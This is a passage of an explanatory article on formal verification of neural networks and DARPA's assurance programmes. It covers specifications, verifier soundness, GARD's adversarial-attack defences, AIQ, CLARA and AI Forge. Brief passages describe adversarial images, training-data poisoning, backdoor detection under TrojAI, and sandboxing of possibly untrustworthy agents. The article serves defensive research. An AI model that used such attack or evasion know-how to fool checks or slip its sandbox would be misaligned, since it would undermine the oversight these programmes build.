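# DARPA's trusted-AI verification research and how far formal verification reaches neural networks

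## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. Ordinary evaluation counts the network's errors on a collection of examples, while a verification result holds for every input in a set, which is usually infinite and includes inputs that nobody has tried. The idea comes from formal methods, the older field that proves computer programs and hardware designs correct. It is most appealing where a rare error can kill, as in aircraft and road vehicles.

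DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of War, is one of the sponsors of this research. The government created it in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion. It pays teams in universities and companies to develop technologies as far as proof of concept. A military buyer wants guarantees before deployment because the alternatives are slow or weak. When DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on vehicles and drones that learn, its manager Sandeep Neema pointed out that existing safety standards assume a human operator and a system that stops learning once in service. Measuring safety by accidents per mile would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but gives little confidence about rare, catastrophic events.

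### A network as a function

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each possible label, with the highest score deciding the answer. The network computes f through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In verification work that function is most often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which is max(0, x). A neuron whose sum is positive is active and outputs the sum; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, so f is fully specified.

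Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two networks small enough to write out in full. Both feed two numbers, x₁ and x₂, to three ReLU neurons and combine the results into one output. The first is

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always come to x₂, so the whole is x₂ plus whatever x₁ has in excess of it. In other words, f returns the larger of its two inputs. The second network has the same shape and different weights:

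g(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

It is much harder to see what g computes. Bollig reports that it returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Each output is close to the larger input, so a reasonable guess is that g also computes the maximum, at least roughly.

### Specifications and the three answers

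To check a guess like that, someone has to turn it into a specification, a precise statement of the inputs considered and of what the output must satisfy for all of them. It has the form

for all x in X, property P holds of f(x),

where X is the set of allowed inputs. (P may refer back to x as well.) A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove the specification or to find a counterexample, meaning an allowed input for which the network violates it. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, verifiers in practice work on the reversed problem and search for an x in X that breaks P. That is why the literature labels a proved property "unsat": the search for a violation is unsatisfiable.

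The guess about g can be written as a specification in which X is the set of all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10 and P is "the output is within 0.1 of the larger input". This specification is false, because at (10, 0) the network outputs 10.853, which is off by 0.853. The three values that seemed to support the guess came from other inputs. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by evaluating g once.

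Now shrink X to pairs of numbers between 5 and 10. The first two neurons are then always active, because their sums cannot fall below 2.65 and 4.65. The third is active only when x₁ is larger than x₂. That leaves two cases, and in each of them g is a plain linear formula:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then g exceeds the larger input by 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂.
- If x₁ > x₂, then g exceeds it by 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂.

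For inputs between 5 and 10, both expressions lie between −0.006 and 0.032, so the specification holds for all of the infinitely many pairs. This is a complete formal proof about a neural network, and it is short because only one neuron could switch between active and inactive. Each additional neuron that can switch may double the number of cases, and real networks have thousands of them.

The third possible answer is "unknown". For the same square, a verifier that doesn't split into cases and records only the lowest and highest value each neuron can take would find that g lies between about 4.6 and 15.4. These bounds are correct but far too loose to show that the output stays within 0.1 of any value, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample. A verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown".

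Soundness and completeness describe how far one can rely on a verifier's answers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats them as the most important classification of verifiers from a safety point of view. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. The crude method in the last paragraph is sound but incomplete. Splitting into cases until none remain is sound and complete, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

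For safety, unsoundness is the worse defect, since a wrong "proved" could lead someone to deploy the system. The scoring of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer of either kind earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce a counterexample, which the organisers then run through the network.

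Specifications for practical classifiers have the same form as the one for g. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. X contains every image in which each pixel's brightness is within 0.1 of that pixel's brightness in a given image, and P requires the label to stay the same. Even if each pixel could take only three values in that range, X would contain more than 10³⁷⁴ images, too many to test one by one.

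### A test, a proof and a statistical guarantee

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) studies a small classifier on which three kinds of evidence can be compared. The classifier takes six numbers describing the trajectories of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. It came with 500 properties, each requiring a certain behaviour over a range of inputs. The network is small enough for formal verifiers to settle all 500, of which 328 are true and 172 have counterexamples.

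A test runs the classifier on one pair of trajectories. A wrong answer is a counterexample that proves the property false, but a right answer doesn't prove that the classifier is right about any other pair.

A formal proof covers every pair of trajectories in the range, so it requires no assumption about which pairs will occur on the road.

A statistical guarantee bounds how often the classifier fails, with stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The simplest way to get one is to draw inputs at random and count the failures. If N independent draws produce no failure, the failure rate is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. Webb and colleagues drew 10 billion inputs for each property, uniformly from the allowed range, which would put the bound at about 3 in 10 billion if no draw failed. For 8 of the 172 false properties, the draws turned up no violation even though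 counterexamples exist. This is consistent with the statistical bound, which allows failures that are extremely rare under that distribution.

Blind sampling is also inefficient, and the work's main contribution was a better way to search for rare failures. The method draws 10,000 inputs, keeps the 10% closest to violating the property, and randomly changes copies of these until it has 10,000 new inputs that are all at least as close. It repeats this until violations appear. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives an estimate of the failure rate. The method found counterexamples to all 172 false properties, typically in about 3 seconds per run, compared with about 3 minutes for blind sampling. It correctly estimated a failure rate of zero for the 328 true properties, but it cannot guarantee that such an estimate is right, because it stops once the rate falls below a chosen threshold.

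Whether the weaker guarantee is good enough depends on where the inputs come from. Webb and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit a setting with an effective adversary, who will look for a failing input however rare it is. Military systems often face such adversaries. The bound also applies only while inputs follow the stated distribution, and trajectories in real traffic are not spread uniformly over a box. But engineers who certify aircraft are used to working with failure probabilities. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, note that the aviation guideline ARP 4754 calls for quantified reliability, which a failure rate provides but a result of "false" alone does not.

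Sampling is also much faster. On some aircraft collision-avoidance networks of around 300 neurons, an exact method for computing the share of violating inputs failed to finish within 24 hours, while the sampling method that Levy and colleagues used took under 16 minutes. However, the sampling method relies on the network's confidence scores following a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.

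### Why proofs about ordinary software do not carry over

Proofs about programs are almost as old as programs. Albarghouthi traces them to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a small routine computes the factorial of its input. Turing broke the routine into single instructions, proved a short lemma about each, and combined the lemmas into a proof of the whole. He could do this because the factorial already had a mathematical definition that the routine could be proved to match, and because the programmer had included each instruction for a reason, which suggested what to prove about it.

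A trained network usually lacks both. Nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. People therefore verify partial requirements, such as that small changes to a picture do not change its label. Even these are hard to state for the right inputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, observe that the inputs a network will meet in operation mostly have no precise definition, so specifications tend to cover small regions around known examples. According to the experience report *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), the result is a lack of real guarantees for unseen data.

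The parts of a trained network are no more useful for a proof than the whole. A reader can say what each neuron is for in the first of Bollig's two examples, but the weight 1.13 in the second has no stated purpose. Training produced such values because together they fit the data, so there is no designer's intention for a proof to use as a lemma. Albarghouthi nevertheless maintains that proofs about networks follow Turing's style, and they do in the sense that a verifier works through the operations and derives a fact about each. But a machine has to compute all those facts from the weights, with no indication of which will matter.

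In another respect, neural networks are easier to verify than ordinary software. An ordinary feed-forward network has no loops and always finishes. For ReLU networks and specifications built from linear inequalities, Bollig proves that an algorithm can always decide in principle whether the network meets the specification, whereas no algorithm can do so for software in general. In practice, existing software verifiers struggle with networks written out as programs. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading tools on 912 pieces of neural network code in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of them and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

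Software verifiers account for the machine's actual arithmetic, which specialised network verifiers often leave out. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), a common replacement for the S-shaped "sigmoid" functions that some networks apply at their neurons, and one that takes less computation. With exact real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and slightly less for an input about three millionths larger. Rounding errors of this kind can add up across layers. They are large enough to invalidate many proofs that treat the network as a function on real numbers, so a verifier that is sound for the mathematical f can still be wrong about the code that runs.

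Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem. A network's size alone is a poor guide to which of its properties can be verified. The networks in their 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters, in a set built to test the verifiers, to an image classifier with 138 million. For the classifier, some specifications let a single pixel vary and others let all 150,528 input values vary, so the same network posed problems of very different difficulty.

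## What DARPA's programmes set out to guarantee

DARPA has used the word "guarantee" for several different things. In 2017 it meant that a vehicle with neural networks on board would stay safe, and by 2024 it meant that someone could predict how well a language model would do on questions it had not yet been given. The evidence DARPA asked for also changed, from proofs and monitored assumptions to test scores and audit records.

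### Assured Autonomy: vehicles that learn

According to *Assured Autonomy*, Neema's 2017 presentation of the DARPA programme to prospective bidders, engineers can give a safety assurance for electronic brakes that a driver applies. They cannot do so for brakes that a car applies by itself to avoid a collision, because a trained network interprets the camera image and the controller keeps learning how the car responds. Neema cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the road testing otherwise needed would take 11 billion miles and 500 years of driving and cost $6 billion.

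DARPA calls a part like that network a learning-enabled component, meaning one whose behaviour depends on knowledge acquired through learning. The programme's hypothesis was that engineers could still build an assurance case for a vehicle with such parts. An assurance case is reasoning from evidence, such as proofs and test results, to the claim that a system is safe. Engineers finish the assurance case for a conventional system before the system enters service. For a vehicle with learning-enabled components, Neema proposed to base the case partly on conditional evidence, which is valid only while certain assumptions hold, and to install monitors that check those assumptions during operation. For example, a result about a perception network may apply only to scenes like those in its training data, so a monitor has to detect when scenes differ from that data.

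The guarantee therefore covered the whole vehicle and was provisional. DARPA's programme web page, *Assured Autonomy*, calls this "continual assurance". Engineers give an assurance at design time, and the system then monitors, updates and re-evaluates it as the system and its surroundings change. DARPA contrasted this with safety standards that prescribe a development process. Engineers would instead state the safety goals explicitly and collect evidence that the system meets them.

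Neema divided the work into four technical areas: tools for design and verification, monitors and safer learning methods, assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate during operation, and vehicles for testing these. The example platform was an unmanned ship that trails another vessel while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. DARPA planned to use two platforms to show that the tools were not tied to one kind of vehicle. It barred the teams that supplied the platforms from working in the other three areas.

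The presentation also set out targets for each phase:

| Measure | Before the programme | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that design-time tools can handle | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 complex ones |
| Computing overhead of the monitors | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
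| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

The dimensions are the variables that describe the state of the system, such as its position and speed. Neema labelled the figures as illustrations and told bidders to propose measures suited to their own methods. The figures are still ambitious, since the last row would cut the physical trials to between 10 and 100. But no row sets how safe the vehicle has to be at the end, so a team could have met every target without quantifying the risk of a collision.

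The programme was scheduled to run from May 2018 to April 2022, in phases of 18, 15 and 15 months. DARPA promised publicly available tools that engineers could add to their existing design software, and its page links to a portal that collects them. In May 2022 the Pentagon's office for operational testing published a listing, DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), which repeats the programme's aims but doesn't evaluate its results. DARPA's page doesn't report how the tools did against the 2017 targets either. Readers have to look for results in the experiments that the funded teams ran on particular vehicles.

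### GARD: attacks on classifiers

A monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes may not help much against someone who designs an input to look normal. When DARPA (2019) announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), it gave the example of a stop sign with small visual alterations. A person would still read the sign correctly, but a self-driving car's vision software mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

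The solicitation, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), gives a pessimistic account of the field. Researchers kept publishing defences that others then broke, and some theoretical work suggested that deep networks would always be open to attack. DARPA considered adversarial training promising. In this method, the network learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered to fool it. This can protect against any method of attack that stays within a chosen distance of the original input, but only for the measure of distance used in training. A proof of local robustness, the property that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one, has the same limitation. If the proof allows every pixel to change slightly, it does not cover a sticker that changes a few pixels completely.

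DARPA's hypothesis was that a theory of why networks are vulnerable would lead to defences against whole categories of attack. It wanted defence algorithms with performance bounds that depend explicitly on the threat and the resources available, and it excluded proposals aimed only at particular attacks. The threats included corrupting the training data and manipulating inputs later, through changes to digital files or physical objects. The attacker might know every weight in the network or almost nothing about it. Every team had to defend still-image classifiers on datasets as large as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and also work on audio or video.

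The programme was to last 48 months, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. One technical area covered theory and defences, and the other covered an evaluation framework with realistic scenarios. DARPA did not let any organisation work in both, so that nobody would test their own defences. Intel led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020) describes their award as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

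GARD relied only on published attacks, including those that appeared while it was running, and participants were not to invent new ones for their research. A defence that did well in its evaluations had therefore withstood only the attacks known at the time. This was useful evidence but fell short of a guarantee, because new attacks regularly defeated old defences.

GARD's best-documented products are tools for testing. In December, DARPA (2021) described two. Armory is a virtual testbed that runs known attacks against a defence in repeatable scenarios. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library that predates the programme, and GARD paid for its further development. The programme page, DARPA's *GARD*, also lists APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that confuse object detectors, and a Google Research collection of "test dummies" that represent common approaches to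 defence. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE and the University of Chicago also contributed to these resources.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that some of GARD's tools had gone to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports his remarks and the Pentagon's last budget requests for GARD, which were $10 million for fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. By then DARPA's wider AI Next campaign had invested more than $2 billion since 2018. Turek described the defences as state of the art. The solicitation had called for bounds, but neither the article nor DARPA's page mentions one that any of the defences satisfies.

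### ANSR and AIQ: from classifiers to generative models

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR) dealt with how to build neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules that people can read and a computer can reason about. According to West Point, the US Army's military academy, one award provided $6.4 million over four years for a project called TrinityNS, including $1 million for the academy's own researchers. Their partners were SRI International, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Los Angeles. The team wanted to build a trustworthy, interpretable model of the world for use on the battlefield.

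Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) turned to generative models, which produce text or images. DARPA's June 2024 solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), stated that no methods existed for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do, or when and why their abilities appear. According to the programme page, DARPA's *AIQ*, evaluators give AI systems the kind of quizzes they would give a person, but there is no reason to expect the same answer if the question is reworded.

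AIQ's hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee a system's capabilities in a quantified way. DARPA distinguishes three levels at which to attempt this:

- Specific problems are individual test questions. Researchers hold some of them back and predict the model's results on those from its results on the rest.
- Classes of problems are groups that call on a coherent ability, defined by the language skill, the type of problem and the subject area. Here a prediction has to cover a whole region of possible questions.
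- Natural classes reverse the task. Given a class of problems, researchers have to say which model will do best, for example whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning. DARPA hopes to find properties of a model's architecture that would answer this even before training.

DARPA splits the work between theory teams and evaluation teams and, as in GARD, no organisation may do both. Theory teams derive results about generalisation, meaning how far performance on some questions carries over to others. DARPA expected mathematicians, statisticians or theoretical computer scientists to lead these teams. Evaluation teams check the results at scale on Llama and at least one other open model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion.

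For specific problems, DARPA wants predictions within 5% of the measured value. This is different from a statistical guarantee on the failure rate. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a prediction of 99.5% would meet the target, even though it puts the failure rate at a tenth of its true value. The target is reasonable for choosing between models or planning how to use one, but it is too coarse for rare and dangerous errors.

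AIQ has two phases of 18 months each. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of architecture. DARPA told bidders to plan for a start on 15 January 2025. On that timetable, the first phase ended in July 2026 and the second will run until January 2028. The programme page lists the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a partner but gives no budget or results.

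### CLARA: a proof for each answer

In February 2026, DARPA opened its Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) programme to proposals. The programme returns to the idea of combining neural networks with logic. According to DARPA's web page *CLARA*, companies usually do this by attaching a specialised reasoning program to a large language model or similar system, which provides weak assurance. In CLARA, logical reasoning is meant to be part of how the learned model is trained and how it reaches its answers.

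In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. Verifiability means that a computer automatically proves each of the system's outputs. Explainability means that an expert in the subject who knows neither logic nor machine learning can follow the proof and edit the knowledge behind it. As evidence that this is possible, Grosof cites a 2015 pilot that used rules to check compliance with a US banking regulation. It was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual procedure and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. The pilot supports the case for rules, but whether the same assurance extends to learned components remains an open question. Grosof lists this as the first of CLARA's two technical challenges. The second is to keep reasoning fast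 enough when the logic is rich.

A proof in this sense covers a single answer, unlike the verification of a network, and shows that the answer follows from the system's rules and facts. If a network supplied one of those facts, the proof does not show that the network was right. Grosof's example is a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. The rule may be clear, but a learned detector still has to recognise the bus.

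A prospective bidder argued to DARPA that guarantees about probabilistic reasoning hold only if the learned components produce accurate probabilities, and asked how likely a threat would have to be before a school bus could fall within the target area. DARPA replied in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that CLARA would focus on inferences that carry probabilities, together with knowledge about those probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. It did not give a threshold or say how a team should establish that the bounds are correct.

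CLARA has two technical areas. Several teams will develop high-assurance methods, while another builds a software library that combines them. A separate group handles independent verification and validation and sets the problems for two hackathons. The targets for the methods are unusually concrete:

- The system must be fully verifiable in both phases, with an error rate no worse than the best existing system for the same task. It must also make correct decisions more reliably than a conventionally built one.
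- It must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning in the first phase, and add a second kind of machine learning in the next.
- The time it takes to produce an answer must grow no faster than a polynomial function of the size of its input. In the second phase this also applies to training.
- In the second phase, it must need less training data than existing systems to reach a given level of competence.

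DARPA limits each award to $2 million across both phases, less than a third of the TrinityNS award under ANSR. Teams have to pay for their own computing out of this sum, and up to $60,000 of it is prize money for the hackathons. The programme covers language models, as a type of neural network, but DARPA will not supply any. The software and algorithms should be open source.

The first phase lasts 15 months and the second 9. DARPA (2026) moved the deadline for proposals to 17 April, the target date for awards to 16 June and the expected start to 22 June 2026. DARPA does not appear to have announced which teams won. If work began on time, the first phase ends in September 2027. It includes the first hackathon and the first full assessment, so results measured against these targets are unlikely before then.

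### AI Forge: evidence about frontier models

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), announced in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST is a close partner. The programme's mainly institutional hypothesis is that early-stage research that companies have no commercial reason to pursue can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. University teams do the research, with access to the leading AI companies' models and computing power.

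DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's first research agenda, grew out of a workshop in January 2026 with eight of those companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. It has three thrusts. Interpretability is about making a system's behaviour understandable to people, control about making it reliably carry out what they intend, and adversarial robustness about keeping it working under deliberate attack. Each thrust contains five challenges. Nine of the 15 ask for something verifiable or provable:

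| Thrust | Challenge | What should be verifiable or provable |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Failures that follow a long series of interactions | Records of what the system did, so that people can find the cause |
| Interpretability | Automated explanations | The explanations themselves |
| Interpretability | AI systems for scientific discovery | The correctness of their results |
| Control | Steerable models | Evidence of a model's uncertainty and of its adherence to the operator's intent |
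| Control | Provenance | The history of every component, from training to deployment |
| Control | Sandboxes for AI agents | Limits on an agent's actions, permissions and access to information |
| Robustness | Compromised training data | A limit on how much suspect data can influence the model |
| Robustness | Groups of AI agents | The security of the protocols by which they coordinate |
| Robustness | Continual learning | Protection against slow poisoning of the data stream |

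"Verifiable" has a broad meaning in this list. A signed record of where a component came from is verifiable, but it doesn't show that the component behaves well. The demands closest to formal verification concern sandboxes, which DARPA wants to be provably secure by construction, and the protocols for groups of agents. Both call for proofs about the ordinary software around the model. DARPA assumes that the agent inside the sandbox may be untrustworthy, but it still accepts compromises for speed, such as checking only high-stakes actions before they happen and auditing the rest statistically. None of the 15 challenges includes proving that a language model's output will satisfy a specification for every input in a set.

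The remaining six challenges are about causal explanations, the reasoning of agents, intervention while a system runs, predictive testing, adaptive attackers and benchmarks. The predictive testing challenge resembles AIQ, but researchers should also estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, as well as average performance. The agenda sets no numerical target for any challenge, whereas Assured Autonomy, AIQ and CLARA all gave bidders figures or thresholds to aim for.

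In its request for information, DARPA expected projects to last up to a year and cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The first cycle capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website. Riverside Research, a non-profit, collects the proposals, and a governing council chooses the teams after a day of pitches. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. AI Forge is a $40 million programme, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, which reproduces a department statement. That would pay for at most 26 projects at the first cycle's cap, before any spending on computing or administration.

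By the autumn of 2026 the programme had many participants but little research to show. The GovSignals page lists 129 institutions in the forum but no active projects or published outcomes. The page is undated, so projects may have started since. GovSignals' *AI Forge* lists the first cycle as closed. DARPA has already revised the agenda, as it planned to do every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle and gives 23 October as the date for the next schedule.

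Two changes in the second agenda matter for verification. It no longer has a challenge named after training data, provenance or groups of agents, although this work may continue under broader headings such as keeping AI secure through "compromise and disruption". It also adds a fourth thrust, AI Assurance, which covers how to check scientific results that exceed human expertise and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The second question is close to the one Neema put to bidders in 2017, but the system is now likely to be a general-purpose model with no fixed set of sensors and controls.

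### Other defence funders

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has funded TrojAI, a programme on detecting hidden backdoors in trained models. Its five newest AI programmes apply AI to tasks such as circuit design and working out where a video was filmed (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*). The research offices of the Army, Air Force and Navy support basic science at universities. In fiscal year 2026, 20 teams will share $150 million from their joint programme, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. A $7.5 million award from the joint programme supports a five-year project, led from Rutgers University, on the mathematics of combining machine learning with rule-based reasoning (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*).

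## Which properties can be written down

A DARPA solicitation can require a vehicle to be safe or a classifier to be robust. Before running a verifier, someone has to turn "safe" or "robust" into a specification, with its input set X and condition P. Proofs and statistical guarantees both take the specification as given, so neither can show that it omits something important. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label satisfies any robustness specification.

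The benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 give a good idea of which properties people have managed to write down. Verification researchers proposed many of them, and an aircraft supplier and specialists in power grids and control proposed others. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions.

### Properties of one network

Most existing methods deal with local robustness. For a classifier f and a known input x₀, the specification is

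for all x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every position i, f(x) gives the same label as f(x₀).

In one benchmark, x₀ is a small photograph and ε is 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, so an ε of 1/255 lets every pixel change by up to one level.

Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part in an aircraft. The networks take 400 to 800 input values, mostly sensor readings over time. The output is a number, so robustness here means that the estimate stays close to its original value. The specifications let 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% and keep the rest fixed, so a proof does not cover a fault that disturbs every sensor at once.

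The same networks have to satisfy monotonicity, which means that the output moves in one direction as the input grows:

for all x and x′ with x ≤ x′, f(x) ≤ f(x′).

(The last sign is reversed if the output should fall.) For a network that estimates how long a part will last, a sensible requirement would be that readings indicating more wear never lengthen the estimate. Collins checks this only around particular data points, with shifts of 5% to 20%. Another benchmark checks monotonicity in networks that predict how many records a database query will return.

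Limits on the output over a range of inputs have the form

for all x with l ≤ x ≤ u, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b.

Collins calls these "if-then" properties. If the readings lie in certain ranges, the predicted life must lie in an expected range. A benchmark from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory uses a more elaborate version for networks that predict how to run an electricity grid for a given demand. The prediction should balance the power entering and leaving each node, and keep line flows, generator outputs and voltages within their limits. Since a network rarely meets all these constraints exactly, the specification only requires the worst violation to stay below a tolerance for all demands close to one with a known solution. The proposers acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

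All the specifications so far concern a limited region of inputs. A benchmark called cersyve instead covers the entire bounded state space of a controlled system, which has between two and six state variables. It concerns neural safety certificates. A certificate is a network B that marks states as safe, for example by giving them a value of zero or less. If x⁺ is the state that follows x under the controller, two conditions have to hold for all x:

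- If B(x) ≤ 0, then x satisfies the safety constraint.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

Together they imply that a system starting in a marked state stays safe forever, because each step leads to another marked state. This guarantee is much stronger than robustness around a few examples. To turn it into an ordinary verification problem, the proposers combined the certificate, the controller and a model of the system's dynamics into a single network, so the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

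Lyapunov stability is the property that a system settles at a rest point. One proves it with a function V that behaves like stored energy. V is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, and it must fall along every path:

for all x in the region except the rest point, V(x⁺) < V(x).

The benchmark case is a simplified four-rotor drone that moves in two dimensions. Both the controller and V are trained, and each specification covers a ring of states where V lies between two values. The benchmark also replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so a proof shows that the approximate drone is stable. Extending the proof to the original equations would also require a bound on the approximation error.

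### VNN-LIB and comparisons between runs

A verifier can only use a specification in a format it can read. The competition uses VNN-LIB for specifications and keeps the network in a separate file. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation by listing conditions on the network's inputs and outputs.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array. It also lacked a formal definition, and according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), verifiers ended up accepting incompatible variants of it. When a property did not fit the format, people altered the network. The power-grid team built the calculation of violations, including the sines and cosines, into its networks because VNN-LIB could not express them. Others merged two copies of a network into one file to compare two runs of it. Roy and colleagues object that merging stops the verifier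 from reusing results from one copy when it analyzes the other. The merged file is also not the one that will be deployed.

Version 2.0 allows several networks in a query, each with several inputs and outputs, and conditions on the values of hidden neurons. An "equal-to" declaration tells the verifier that two of the networks are the same one, run twice. "Isomorphic-to" means that they have the same structure but different weights, as before and after retraining or quantisation (storing weights with less precision). An engineer can now directly express properties such as these:

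- Monotonicity: for any two inputs with x ≤ x′, f(x) ≤ f(x′).
- Fairness: if x and x′ differ only in sensitive features, such as an applicant's gender, f(x) and f(x′) give the same decision.
- Equivalence: for all x in X, f₁(x) and f₂(x) give the same label.
- Global robustness: for any two inputs within ε of each other, f(x) and f(x′) give the same label.

Bollig writes out the fairness and equivalence formulas and suggests that a much smaller network can safely replace a large one if the two are equivalent on the inputs that matter. The fairness formula is weaker than it looks, because a lender's network could satisfy it and still discriminate by postcode if postcode is correlated with ethnicity and does not count as a sensitive feature.

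Global robustness would remove the dependence on known examples, but the simple formula above is too strict. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between labels, and two almost identical inputs on either side of it violate the formula. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) therefore require the labels to agree only if the network's confidence in both is high. This makes sense where a person reviews the uncertain cases. Comparing two runs also takes a lot of computation. The previous best method for confidence-based global robustness handled networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. Athavale and colleagues reach 500, while tools for local robustness can handle thousands.

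A VNN-LIB 2.0 query also specifies how to treat rounding. By default, it refers to the network's actual number format, such as 32-bit floating point. An author who accepts a proof that ignores rounding and uses exact real numbers now has to declare the numbers as type "real".

The format still can't express some properties. Its conditions can contain only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, so a sine has to be part of the network. Because the verifier searches for a single violation, the format can express that something holds for all inputs, but not that every possible output has some input that produces it. Bollig's more general logic can express both.

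All the benchmarks in the competition's main track had a 2.0 version in 2026, but only four, with 200 of the 3,618 problems, existed solely in the new format. Judging by their names, two of these four apply monotonicity and comparisons between networks to ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The competition still mostly measures how one network behaves on one input at a time.

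### The specification gap

Electricity demand and a drone's position have physical meanings, so an engineer can say which values matter. A single pixel has no such meaning. A car maker would like to prove that

for all images x that show a pedestrian, f(x) = "pedestrian",

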